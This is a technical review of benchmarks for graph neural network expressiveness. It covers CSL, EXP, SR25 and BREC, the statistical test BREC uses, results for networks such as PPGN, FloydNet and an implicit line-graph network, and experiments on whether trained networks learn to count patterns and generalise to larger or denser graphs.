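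Each class contains one graph, so networks train and test on the same 15 graphs. A network that cannot separate any of them gets one right, or 6.67%. Another version of the task skips training and compares the outputs for all 105 pairs of graphs. In *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks*, a network misses a pair if the outputs differ by less than 0.001 in each of 100 runs with random weights. All eight networks tested, including PPGN, missed all 105 pairs.

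Networks that go beyond 3-WL can solve SR25. In *From Relational Pooling to Subgraph GNNs* (2023), message passing with at least two marked nodes scored 100% on both EXP and SR25, while an older network with one marked node scored 100% on EXP and 6.67% on SR25. Message passing with random features can in theory approximate any invariant function, but *MAG-GNN* (2023) reports that this method scores no better than chance on SR25.

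### Why scores jump from chance to 100%

If a deterministic invariant network produces only $c$ distinct outputs on the 15 graphs of SR25, it can classify at most one graph per output correctly, so its accuracy is at most $c/15$. The corresponding limit on CSL is $c/10$. A score between chance and 100% therefore requires a network that separates some of the graphs but not others.

This is uncommon because one recipe produced all the graphs in each set, and every graph in CSL and SR25 has the same size and degrees as the others in its set. A network that cannot distinguish two of the graphs usually cannot distinguish the rest either. Once its outputs differ, the network only has to memorise a label for each graph in CSL and SR25, since the test graphs are copies of the training graphs. The test graphs in EXP have new planar parts, but their cores also appear in training.

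Small changes to a network can thus produce large gains. When Tahmasebi and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in their recursive network from radius 1 to radius 2, its accuracy on EXP rose from 50.0% to 99.8%. *Graph Self-Supervised Learning with Learnable Structural and Positional Encodings* (2025) reports a gain over the best earlier method of 0.8 percentage points on CSL and 93.4 points on SR25. Earlier networks had already nearly solved CSL but performed at chance level on SR25, so the difference between these gains is a poor measure of how much better the new method is.

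Some networks get intermediate scores. ChebNet is a message-passing network that also uses the largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which is the diagonal matrix of node degrees minus the adjacency matrix. It separated 529 of the 600 EXP pairs and missed the 71 whose two graphs had the same largest eigenvalue. The two graphs can have the same largest eigenvalue when it comes from the planar part, which they share. Separating 529 pairs and classifying the rest at random would give an expected accuracy of at most about 94%, and ChebNet scored 82%.

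### Three complaints

Wang and Zhang argue that these datasets are too easy, too coarse and too small. CSL and EXP are clearly too easy, since most recent networks stronger than 1-WL score close to 100% on both. No network bounded by 3-WL can solve SR25, but the dataset can't be used to rank the networks that do solve it.

The datasets are too coarse because networks with very different abilities can get the same score. N²-GNN scored 100% on all three, yet Feng and colleagues found that it separated only 71.8% of the pairs in BREC, Wang and Zhang's own benchmark. At the low end, a network that only guesses on SR25 might be no stronger than GIN or as strong as PPGN.

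The third complaint is that these datasets contain few different structures. EXP's 1,200 graphs contain only six cores, and CSL's 150 graphs are copies of ten. SR25's 15 graphs are all different, but they share one set of parameters. Bouritsas and colleagues tested their network on seven families of strongly regular graphs, one of which has 3,854 members, or more than seven million pairs. A perfect score on SR25 is weak evidence of how well a network would separate the graphs in a family that large.

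### Checking an implementation

The datasets remain useful for checking that a program behaves as it should in theory. GIN without extra features must score 10% on CSL, and a network no more powerful than 3-WL must fail to distinguish every pair in SR25. If either does better, its output may depend on the node numbering or on rounding errors, or the proof may be wrong. If a network scores at chance level on CSL despite a proof that it can separate the classes, the code or the training may be at fault.

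A model can also score well because of an error, so the check should include pairs of isomorphic graphs. Li, Großmann and Wolf (2024), in *Enhancing GNNs with Architecture-Agnostic Graph Transformations*, added 600 such pairs to EXP. Plain GIN missed all the original pairs and correctly gave equal outputs for all the new ones. With eigenvectors of the Laplacian as extra features, GIN missed 324 original pairs, but it also separated 26 pairs of isomorphic graphs. Li and colleagues attribute this to numerical inaccuracy. Eigenvectors are also not unique, since reversing the sign of one gives another, so two copies of a graph can receive different features. GIN may therefore have separated some of the 276 other original pairs because of the same kind of error. When the extra feature was instead the size of each node's surroundings, GIN missed no original pairs and separated no isomorphic ones.

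*Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* also compares all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, which form about 61 million pairs. 1-WL fails to distinguish 312 pairs, and 3-WL distinguishes them all. PPGN also separated every pair, as theory predicts, while GIN failed on 386, 74 more than 1-WL. The paper suggests that the threshold for counting two outputs as equal was too high for some pairs, or that three layers were too few.

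## BREC: 400 graph pairs tested one at a time

Wang and Zhang built BREC, the Benchmark for Realised GNN Expressiveness, to give finer scores than CSL, EXP and SR25, where networks mostly just pass or fail. It contains 800 graphs in 400 fixed pairs, and a network's score is the number of pairs it distinguishes. The two graphs in each pair are non-isomorphic, but 1-WL cannot distinguish them, so GIN scores 0.

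### The four groups

| Group | Pairs | 3-WL separates | 4-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Regular: simple | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Regular: strongly regular | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Regular: 4-vertex condition | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Regular: distance-regular | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Extension | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CFI, easiest | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| CFI, harder | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| CFI, hardest | 20 | 0 | 0 |
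| Total | 400 | 270 | 380 |

The basic pairs are ten-node graphs whose nodes do not all have the same degree. Wang and Zhang ran 1-WL on 11.7 million graphs of this size and found 83,074, fewer than 1%, that it could not distinguish from at least one other. They drew the 60 pairs at random from these.

Of the four kinds of regular pairs, 3-WL can distinguish only the simple ones. A strongly regular graph meets the 4-vertex condition if the number of edges among the common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether those two nodes are adjacent. Distance-regular graphs generalise strongly regular ones. In a distance-regular graph, the number of nodes at distance $j$ from one node and $k$ from another depends only on the distance between those two nodes. 2-FWL therefore distinguishes node pairs only by their distance, so it fails on these graphs, as does 3-WL, which is equally powerful.

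The extension pairs are for comparing networks whose expressive power lies between 1-WL and 3-WL. Papp and Wattenhofer had shown that several extensions of message passing, including counts of small patterns, cannot all be ranked from weakest to strongest. Most of the 100 pairs are ten-node graphs that at least one of these extensions cannot distinguish. For example, giving each node its induced counts of all connected patterns with up to three nodes separates only 5 of the pairs, while using patterns with up to four nodes separates 84.

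The last group applies the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction to base graphs of three to seven nodes, producing graphs with up to 198 nodes, the largest in BREC. It is the only group with pairs that 4-WL cannot distinguish.

### Training on a pair and testing the same pair

Giving each of the 800 graphs its own label would make BREC an 800-way classification task, and a network could fail it for reasons unrelated to separation. Wang and Zhang instead train a fresh network for each pair, usually for about 20 epochs. The network $f$ turns each graph into a vector of 16 numbers, and training reduces the loss

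$$L=\max\left(0,\ \frac{f(G)\cdot f(H)}{\|f(G)\|\,\|f(H)\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two output vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so training pushes the outputs apart. If the network cannot separate the graphs, the two vectors are equal and the loss stays at 1 for any weights.

On a computer, the two vectors may differ slightly even then, because renumbering the nodes changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding errors. The evaluation has to decide whether a difference is larger than this noise. It makes $q=32$ randomly renumbered copies of each graph, matches them up, and computes the differences $d_i=f(G_i)-f(H_i)$. From these it calculates

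$$\bar d=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q} d_i,\qquad S=\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{i=1}^{q}(d_i-\bar d)(d_i-\bar d)^{\top},\qquad T^2=q\,\bar d^{\top}S^{-1}\bar d.$$

This is Hotelling's T-squared test, a version of the t-test for vectors. $S$ describes how much the differences vary from copy to copy, and multiplying by its inverse measures the average difference against that variation. For outputs of length $p$, the threshold is

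$$\frac{(q-1)\,p}{q-p}\,F_{p,\,q-p},$$

where $F_{p,q-p}$ is the value that the corresponding F-distribution exceeds 5% of the time. With $q=32$ and $p=16$, this comes to 72.34.

In a smaller example, if the network outputs a single number and the test uses four copies of each graph, $T^2$ is four times the squared mean divided by the variance, and the threshold is 10.1.

| Four differences | Mean | $T^2$ | Verdict |
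|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021, 0.019, 0.020, 0.020 | 0.02 | 2,400 | separated |
| 0.03, −0.02, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.8 | not separated |

The average difference is the same in both rows, but in the second it could easily be noise.

A second check compares copies of $G$ with other copies of $G$. $T^2$ should stay below the threshold; if it doesn't, the network's output depends on how the nodes are numbered or on rounding. A pair counts as separated only if $T^2$ is above the threshold for the two different graphs and below it for the copies of $G$.

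Earlier papers often used a fixed cut-off instead, which Wang and Zhang show can fail badly. With a cut-off of 0.0001, PPGN appeared to separate 392 of the 400 pairs, but it also appeared to separate 189 graphs from renumbered copies of themselves. Raising the cut-off to 0.1 still left 107 of these false positives.

BREC's actual error rate is lower than the 5% in the threshold. If each graph had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a network would almost never pass the second check on all 400, which Wang and Zhang require before they accept a result. One reason the rate is lower is that the benchmark adds a small constant, $10^{-7}$, to the diagonal of $S$ so that minute differences do not count as significant.

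BREC has no held-out test graphs. It trains the network on a pair of graphs and tests it on renumbered copies of the same two graphs. The published score is the best of ten runs with different random seeds. A high score therefore shows that training can find weights that separate many individual pairs, but not that one set of weights separates them all or that the network would do well on unseen graphs.

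### The 2024 results

Wang and Zhang tested 16 neural networks and several conventional algorithms. They also worked out a theoretical limit for each network by replacing its trainable layers with exact encodings. The last column of the table gives the score with random weights and no training.

| Method | Basic | Regular | Extension | CFI | Total | Limit | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
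| 3-WL | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 | | |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 | 301 | 267 |
| KP-GNN | 60 | 106 | 98 | 11 | 275 | 291 | 253 |
| GSN | 60 | 99 | 95 | 0 | 254 | 254 | 254 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 | 270 | 212 |
| DropGNN | 52 | 41 | 82 | 2 | 177 | 251 | 8 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 | 83 | 79 |

(A few of the percentages printed in the original do not match the counts. One row gives 99 of 140 as 85%.)

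The Graph Substructure Network (GSN) reaches its limit without training because a conventional program has already counted the patterns. Graphormer, a graph transformer, receives the shortest-path distance between every two nodes. Nearly all distances in small, dense graphs are 1 or 2, so even a perfect test based on them separates only 83 of the 400 pairs.

KP-GNN collects information separately from the nodes at each distance and uses the edges among those nodes. This lets it separate 56 more regular pairs than 3-WL. I²-GNN, which marks two adjacent nodes at a time, separates 50 more than 3-WL. Both do much worse than 3-WL on CFI pairs.

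CFI pairs are hard for these networks because the graphs look the same within a short distance of every node. Wang and Zhang tested this with an idealised algorithm that gives each node the exact structure within a fixed number of steps. With three steps, the algorithm separates all 300 pairs in the other groups but no CFI pairs. With six steps it separates 385 of the 400 pairs, and with ten it separates all of them. GSN counts patterns of at most four nodes, so its score of 0 on CFI pairs is expected.

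Wang and Zhang found that a larger neighbourhood does not always help a trained network, since it also brings in irrelevant nodes. They tuned the neighbourhood's radius, and the best value ranged from one step to eight.

DropGNN's result also depends heavily on how many random samples it combines. For each sample, the network deletes nodes at random and runs message passing on what remains. It separated 177 pairs with 100 samples and 260 with 1,200, more than its supposed limit of 251. The limit is probably not a true upper bound, because it comes from an algorithm that marks one node at a time, while DropGNN can delete several at once.

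### Why PPGN misses CFI pairs that 3-WL separates

PPGN matches 3-WL on the first three groups. The whole difference between their totals comes from the CFI pairs, where PPGN separates 23 and 3-WL separates 60. In theory, PPGN has the power of 3-WL, so a sufficiently wide and deep network could separate all 60 with suitable weights.

Depth alone does not explain the gap. 3-WL separates 217 BREC pairs after three rounds, 264 after four and 270 after five. Only 210 of the pairs it can separate are in the first three groups, whose graphs are mostly compact, so the late gains must come largely from the CFI group. PPGN had five layers, one for each round. Wang and Zhang settled on five by adding layers until the score stopped improving, and they note that extra layers can blur the differences between vectors.

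The problem seems to be preserving a small difference through all five layers. The proof of PPGN's power requires far more channels than the 32 in the network Wang and Zhang tested. The graphs in a CFI pair are locally identical, so their vectors start to differ only in the last layers, and rounding or the final summation can then erase that difference.

Results from PPGT, the graph transformer of Ma and colleagues, give some support to this explanation. Like PPGN, PPGT cannot exceed 3-WL. Its sine and cosine encoding, which only enlarges small differences in the input, raised its score on CFI pairs from 8 to 24.

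FloydNet gives the clearest evidence that a neural network can do better within the same limit. Yu and colleagues report that it separates exactly the same 270 BREC pairs as 3-WL, including all 60 CFI pairs. Width does not explain this result, because each vector had only two numbers. The network had 32 layers and used double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 decimal digits instead of the usual seven. For this test, Yu and colleagues also changed the normalisation and removed part of each layer. Because they made these changes together, the result cannot show which one mattered most.

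FloydNet matches 3-WL on all 400 pairs, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. 3-WL is only an upper limit on FloydNet's ability to distinguish graphs, and FloydNet can fall short of it because attention averages its inputs.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Wang and Zhang described BREC as far from saturated. Later networks have raised scores mostly by adding features or storing vectors for larger tuples.

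| Network | Basic | Regular | Extension | CFI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGT without sine and cosine encoding | 60 | 50 | 100 | 8 | 218 |
| PPGT | 60 | 50 | 100 | 24 | 234 |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGT with I²-GNN encodings | 60 | 120 | 100 | 24 | 304 |
| FloydNet with KP-GNN features | 60 | 106 | 100 | 60 | 326 |
| Implicit line-graph 3-GNN, untrained | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |
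| 3-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 399 |

In 2024, Jin and colleagues had already raised the number of pairs PPGN separates from 233 to 305 by adding homomorphism counts for all connected patterns of up to five nodes as features. GIN, which separates none by itself, reached 276 with the same counts. Some of these patterns contain a four-clique, so their treewidth is too high for 3-WL to count them, and PPGN went from separating 50 regular pairs to 120.

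FloydNet is weak on the regular group and KP-GNN on the CFI group. With KP-GNN's precomputed features added, FloydNet separates as many regular pairs as KP-GNN does and still separates all 60 CFI pairs that it separates without them.

3-FloydNet and 4-FloydNet store vectors for triples and quadruples of nodes. They can distinguish at most the graphs that 3-FWL and 4-FWL can, which are 4-WL and 5-WL in the numbering used here. Yu and colleagues report that each model separates the same BREC pairs as its corresponding test. Even 5-WL therefore fails to separate one CFI pair. 4-FloydNet needs an enormous amount of computation, because a graph of 198 nodes has 1.5 billion quadruples and each needs 198 replacements in every layer. Yu and colleagues call their higher-order versions a proof of concept.

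### The implicit line-graph network

Yang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman*, presents another way to distinguish graphs that 3-WL cannot. The line graph of a graph has one node for each original edge, and two of its nodes are adjacent if the original edges share an endpoint. Hassler Whitney proved in 1932 that a connected graph can be recovered from its line graph unless the line graph is a triangle, which is the line graph of both the triangle and the three-leaf star.

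Yang shows that running a Weisfeiler-Leman test on line graphs instead of the original graphs weakens 1-WL and 2-WL but strengthens 3-WL. On line graphs, 1-WL and 2-WL separate no new pairs and lose some that they separate on the originals. Apart from Whitney's exception, 3-WL still separates every pair of connected graphs that it separates directly, and it also separates some pairs that it cannot separate directly. Yang checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, that 3-WL keeps the pairs it already separates.

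Four-cliques show where the extra power comes from. Take two edges $ab$ and $cd$ with no endpoint in common. An edge that touches both must be $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ or $bd$. If all four are present, the nodes $a,b,c,d$ form a four-clique. In the line graph, this means that the non-adjacent nodes $ab$ and $cd$ have four common neighbours, and 2-FWL counts common neighbours in its first round. Every four-clique contains three such pairs of opposite edges, each in two orders, so

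$$\text{number of four-cliques}=\tfrac16\,\big|\{(e,f): e,f \text{ disjoint, with four common neighbours in the line graph}\}\big|.$$

The rook's graph has 48 of these ordered pairs and the Shrikhande graph has none, so one round is enough to separate them.

Yang's implicit line-graph 3-GNN imitates this test. It stores a vector for each ordered pair of edges $(e,f)$ and updates it using each possible third edge $g$. It is "implicit" because it checks whether two edges are adjacent in the line graph by comparing their endpoints, without building the line graph. This saves some memory, but the vectors for pairs of edges still take up most of it. An SR25 graph has 25 nodes and 150 edges, so it has 22,500 ordered pairs of edges but only 625 ordered pairs of nodes. On all 15 SR25 graphs, the exact tests took 0.2 seconds for 3-WL, 48 seconds for 4-WL and 230 seconds for the line-graph test.

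On BREC, the exact line-graph test separates 359 pairs. It misses the 40 harder CFI pairs and one distance-regular pair. The untrained network, with random weights, separates the same 359 pairs. It has five layers, so separating the 60 easiest CFI pairs doesn't require FloydNet's 32. Like FloydNet, it uses double precision. It also applies $\sin(5x)$ between layers, which can magnify small differences.

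### Changes in the test

Yang's score came from a nonstandard procedure. Yang used four copies of each graph instead of 32, and compared distances directly instead of using Hotelling's test. The smallest distance between an output for $G$ and one for $H$ had to exceed the largest distance between two copies of the same graph by at least 0.0027. Yang also used a single run rather than the best of ten.

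The lack of training gives the network no advantage. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, training never lowered a score, and it raised some considerably. The score of δ-k-LGNN, a network that imitates a local version of 2-WL, rose from 58 pairs to 216. Yang's network could not have gained from training on this set, because it had already matched its theoretical limit of 359. However, an untrained score shows that separating weights are easy to find at random, whereas a trained score shows that an optimiser can reach them.

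Some scores also leave out pairs, because Wang and Zhang skipped part of the benchmark when a network needed too much time or memory. They did not test I²-GNN on the 20 pairs with the 4-vertex condition or the 40 harder CFI pairs, which left 340. Its total of 281 is 20 below its theoretical limit, and PPGT with I²-GNN encodings separates 20 more regular pairs than I²-GNN does. Both differences would make sense if I²-GNN can separate the untested 4-vertex pairs, so its score may be too low.

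Researchers could also drop the pairs with disconnected graphs, for instance because a positional encoding requires a path between any two nodes. A percentage computed on the remaining pairs would not be comparable with one computed on the full set.

Adding isomorphic pairs, as Li, Großmann and Wolf did for EXP, changes the meaning of the score even more. If someone added 400 such pairs to BREC and counted correct answers, GIN's score would rise from 0% to 50% because it gives the same output for both graphs in every pair. BREC's check on copies already guards against false differences without adding to the total.

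### What one total hides

GNN-AK and DS-GNN, which both run message passing on many subgraphs, each separated 222 pairs in Wang and Zhang's tests. GNN-AK separated two more basic pairs and two more regular pairs, while DS-GNN separated three more extension pairs and one more CFI pair. KP-GNN, with 275 pairs, and FloydNet, with 270, differ more by group. KP-GNN separated 56 more regular pairs than FloydNet but 49 fewer CFI pairs.

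Whether FloydNet or KP-GNN scores higher overall depends on how many pairs each group contains. If the four groups are weighted equally, FloydNet averages 74% and KP-GNN 71%. Someone choosing between them would do better to compare their scores on the group that most resembles the graphs they care about.

Even the group scores can be misleading, because two networks might separate the same number of pairs but different ones. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by checking their networks on each pair.

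A method with a higher total on BREC may still fail to separate graphs that a lower-scoring method can. On BREC, 4-WL separates all the pairs that the line-graph test separates, plus 21 more. But Yang proves that neither is stronger in general, by giving one pair of graphs that only 4-WL separates and another that only the line-graph test separates.

A single pair can answer such a question when a total score cannot. Pellegrin, Fesser and Weber (2025), in *Enhancing the Utility of Higher-Order Information in Relational Learning*, turned each graph in the first basic pair into a hypergraph, then computed the probability that a random walk on it returns to its starting node within two steps. These probabilities separate the pair, while those computed on the original graphs do not. This result proves that the hypergraph version can separate graphs that the ordinary version cannot, whatever either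 would score on the other 399 pairs.

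## Whether trained networks learn to count

The counting benchmarks test networks on graphs like those they trained on, where a shortcut can give the same answers as a counting rule. Testing on different kinds of graphs can show which one a network learned, because only a real counting rule works on every graph.

### Changing a few edges

Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, searched for small changes to a graph that make an accurate network miscount. They generated 5,000 graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 within a community, depending on the community, and 0.1 between communities. If the communities are equally large, a graph has on average about 70 edges and 21 triangles.

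Campi and colleagues trained PPGN and I²-GNN on 1,500 of these graphs to predict induced counts, five times from different random initial weights. For each trained network, they took 100 test graphs that it counted correctly, then added or deleted edges one at a time. At each step they tried many single changes and kept the one that produced the largest error. They limited the total number of changes to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the average number of edges, or roughly 1, 4, 7 and 18 edges.

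The search needs the exact count after every change. Changing the edge between $i$ and $j$ affects only copies of the pattern that contain both nodes. If no two nodes of the pattern are more than $d$ steps apart, all these copies lie within $d$ steps of $i$. The program therefore recounts only that part of the graph and adds the difference to the old total.

A change counts as a failure if it meets three conditions:

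1. Before the change, the prediction rounds to the true count.
2. After the change, it rounds to a wrong count.
3. The error has more than doubled.

Suppose a graph has 20 triangles and the network predicts 20.2. Deleting an edge that belongs to two triangles leaves 18. If the network now predicts 18.6, which rounds to 19, its error has grown from 0.2 to 0.6 and the change counts as a failure. The third condition excludes graphs on which the network was nearly wrong before the change.

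A stricter version of the search allows only changes that preserve the count. The strictest version also requires the copies to stay the same, because one edge change can destroy an induced copy and create another elsewhere.

The scores below summarise how the share of successful attacks rises with the number of changes. A score of 1 would mean that every attack succeeds at the smallest budget, and 0 that none succeeds at any budget. Because the attacks use a search for the worst changes, the scores are not failure rates for random ones.

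| Network and pattern | Can the architecture count it? | Average error on unchanged test graphs | Any change | Same count | Same copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | yes | 0.014 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| PPGN, four-cycles | no | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PPGN, chordal cycles | no | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | yes | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| I²-GNN, four-cycles | yes | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
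| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | yes | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

PPGN cannot count induced copies of any four-node pattern, whatever its weights, so its high scores on four-cycles and chordal cycles are little evidence about training. Its low error on ordinary test graphs is also no evidence that it learned a counting rule, since its average error was only 0.038 for four-cliques, which it cannot count either.

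PPGN could compute the exact number of triangles by multiplying matrices, yet the search sometimes found edges that create or destroy no triangle but still change its prediction to a wrong whole number. I²-GNN failed on triangles only when the edges changed the true count, which 18 well-placed extra edges can easily double. It seems to have learned to ignore irrelevant edges but not to count accurately far beyond the usual range.

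I²-GNN's results on four-cycles are the best evidence of a gap between what an architecture can represent and what it learns in training. I²-GNN can count every four-node pattern, but it often failed even when changes to the graph left all the four-cycles in place. However, its average error before any change was already 0.25, half the error at which rounding gives the wrong count. The scores in the table broadly follow these initial errors, so the search partly measures how precisely each network had fitted its training distribution.

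Many failures recurred across training runs. Campi and colleagues tested each altered graph on the four other networks of the same type, which had started from different weights. On four-cycles, with any change allowed, the corresponding scores were 0.87 for PPGN and 0.63 for I²-GNN. For PPGN, at least 25 of 500 one-edge attacks on four-cycles fooled all five networks, and the average count in these graphs had not shifted significantly. I²-GNN reached 25 only with larger budgets, at which the counts had shifted. Even when the search kept the count fixed, the graphs that fooled all five networks tended to have more edges than the originals, so large budgets test a network partly on a different kind of graph.

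### Denser graphs

Campi and colleagues also tested both networks on a different distribution, training them on ten-node Erdős-Rényi graphs with edge probability 0.3 and testing them at 0.8, which raises the average number of triangles from about 3 to 61. They then used the dense graphs to retrain only the final layers, which turn a vector for the whole graph into a count. The table gives average errors, measured in copies of the pattern.

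| Network and pattern | Trained and tested on sparse graphs | Trained on sparse, tested on dense | Final layers retrained on dense | Trained and tested on dense graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN, triangles | 0.006 | 2.98 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| I²-GNN, triangles | 0.003 | 3.25 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| PPGN, four-cycles | 0.059 | 5.40 | 0.29 | 0.040 |
| I²-GNN, four-cycles | 0.035 | 2.16 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
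| PPGN, chordal cycles | 0.10 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| I²-GNN, chordal cycles | 0.020 | 6.75 | 1.56 | 0.30 |

Neither network learned an exact rule. An error of 3 triangles out of 61 is about 5%, however, while a network that kept returning the average count from the sparse graphs would be off by 58, so both networks had learned something that carries over to the dense graphs. PPGN's four-cycle error is much larger relative to the true count, since the dense graphs contain only about 10 induced four-cycles on average.

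Retraining the final layers removed between 77% and 98% of the error. The remaining error was still five to nine times that of a network trained on dense graphs from the start. Campi and colleagues conclude that the graph vectors themselves distinguish graphs less well than theory allows. The remaining error partly supports this, but most of the failure lay in the final layers. After retraining, PPGN's triangle error was 0.059, small enough for rounding to give the exact count on most graphs, so its vectors still contained nearly all the necessary information.

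They also argue that a network able to count should do so on any distribution. The theorems do not imply this, because training on sparse graphs does not favour weights that count exactly over others that fit those graphs equally well.

Pre-training on a broad collection of graphs does not necessarily help a network count. *Towards Graph Foundation Models* (2024) tested GPSE, a pre-trained encoder whose output other networks can use as node features. GPSE learned to count cycles only on molecule-like graphs, the one kind in its pre-training set. Adding random regular graphs to that set somewhat improved its counting on Erdős-Rényi graphs, but GPSE still counted far less accurately than the networks Huang and colleagues had trained for the task.

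### Larger graphs

Experiments seem to conflict on whether learned counting generalizes to larger graphs, partly because they hold different quantities constant as the graphs grow. If the edge probability is fixed, going from 10 to 200 nodes multiplies the expected number of triangles by almost 11,000, but the expected triangle density (the share of node triples that form triangles) stays the same. If the average degree $d$ is fixed instead, an Erdős-Rényi graph has about $d^3/6$ triangles at any size, so the density falls as the graph grows.

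In *GraphUniverse*, Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025) trained nine architectures to count triangles in community-structured graphs of 50 to 200 nodes, then tested them on graphs of 250 to 400 and 550 to 700 nodes, keeping the range of average degrees fixed. Three did well at the original size: GIN, GPS (a graph transformer), and Neural Sheaf Diffusion (which learns how to transform vectors as they pass along each edge). GPS remained accurate on the larger graphs, but GIN did not. Neural Sheaf Diffusion also remained accurate, but it ran out of memory on the largest graphs.

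Van Langendonck and colleagues suggest that traditional message-passing networks overfit to the graph sizes in their training set. A shortcut based on degrees would produce the same result. At a fixed average degree, two neighbours of a node are less likely to be adjacent in a larger graph, so each node belongs to fewer triangles on average. A network that estimates triangles from the degrees around each node and adds up the estimates would not account for this decrease, and its total would grow with the graph. We cannot tell from the experiment whether GIN did this. Each node also had random features, which can act as identifiers, so the theorem that GIN cannot count triangles does not strictly apply.

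Predicting a density is easier. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) tested networks on predicting a triangle density, in which each triangle is weighted by numbers attached to its nodes, for graphs of up to 2,000 nodes. The best network was designed to be continuous in the cut norm, a measure under which two large graphs are close if the density of edges between any two groups of nodes is nearly the same in both graphs. Triangle density is also continuous in the cut norm, so a network can predict it well from coarse edge densities, without checking whether any particular three nodes form a triangle.

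Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, found that errors fell as graphs grew, but their model did not have to learn to count because it received the triangle density as an input. They drew an edge probability $p$ between 0.15 and 0.85 for each graph, and the task was to predict $p^3$, the expected triangle density. The model was a linear formula fitted on ten-node graphs, using the measured densities of edges, two-edge paths and triangles. In tests on graphs of 25 to 200 nodes, it was more accurate on larger graphs because they give better estimates of all three densities.

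Tahmasebi and Weber's second model has a separate coefficient for each of the 120 possible triangles on ten numbered nodes. It does not extend naturally to larger graphs, so they applied it to random ten-node parts of those graphs and averaged the results. It also improved with size but was consistently worse than the first model. Inputs defined the same way at every graph size were more useful than indicators of the same triangles.

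### How many training graphs a rule needs

FloydNet's errors fell when it had more training graphs, which suggests that the standard training sets are too small for some networks. Tahmasebi and Weber's theory describes how many examples an accurate rule needs if it must hold at every size. It sorts the target into interactions of order $k$, which correspond to patterns with at most $k$ edges, and compares two quantities:

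$$\text{error}\approx\min_k\Big\{B(k)+\frac{q(k)}{n}\Big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training graphs, $B(k)$ is the part of the target that interactions up to order $k$ do not capture, and $q(k)$ is the number of separate features up to that order. For graphs, $q(k)$ grows roughly like $k^k$. If $B(k)$ shrinks only as a power of $k$, the error falls roughly as a power of $1/\log n$. For example, if the error is proportional to $1/\log n$, halving the error reached with 1,000 training graphs requires a million.

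Counting a fixed pattern avoids this problem. A triangle is a product of three entries of the adjacency matrix, so the triangle density has no interactions above order 3 and $B(3)=0$. The error is then at most about $q(3)/n$, a bound that halves when the training set doubles. This bound applies to a method that fits the right features directly, and it does not guarantee that a graph neural network will find them by gradient descent.

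Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, give conditions under which a small training error does ensure accuracy on graphs of any size. Let $f$ be the network, $f^*$ the target, $x$ a new graph with one node singled out, and $x_i$ a similar training example. Then

$$|f(x)-f^*(x)|\leq|f(x)-f(x_i)|+|f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|+|f^*(x_i)-f^*(x)|.$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small if every possible input is close to a training example and neither the network nor the target changes much between similar inputs. A penalty on large weights keeps the network from changing too quickly.

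Even node degree can violate the last requirement. The nodes of complete graphs can have degree 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. These graphs must be far apart under any measure of similarity in which degree changes gradually, so no finite training set comes close to all of them. The number of triangles at a node can violate the requirement for the same reason. Limiting the degree removes this obstacle for counts at individual nodes, but the total for the whole graph can still grow with the number of nodes. However, the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and a network that sums over each node's neighbours computes degrees correctly at every graph size.

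Wittig and colleagues trained networks to carry out two or three steps of the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, and found weights that also work on much larger graphs. The algorithm repeatedly replaces a node's distance with the smallest distance available through a neighbour. The networks took minimums over neighbours, as the algorithm does, and could recognise the starting node. On one collection of test graphs, their error was 0.0035 at 64 nodes and 0.0030 at 1,024. A standard message-passing network that could not recognise the starting node had errors between 0.84 and 0.99 across the tests. Training can therefore find a general rule when the architecture and the training set closely match the algorithm, but this experiment did not involve counting patterns.

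### Whether gradient descent finds the weights

Weights that separate graphs are often easy to find. On BREC, several networks separated most pairs before any training. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) studied networks with many of their weights removed before training. Networks whose remaining initial weights separated more graphs were more likely to match the full network's accuracy after training. If removing weights from the first layer makes two kinds of node indistinguishable, later layers cannot restore the difference.

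*Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (Franks, Morris and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network's ability to tell graphs apart does not guarantee that it will learn to classify new ones. For some distributions of labelled graphs, a message-passing network can separate every two graphs with different labels, yet no classifier does better than chance outside the training set. If a coin toss decided each graph's label, for example, a network could memorise the training labels but would learn nothing that helped it label new graphs.

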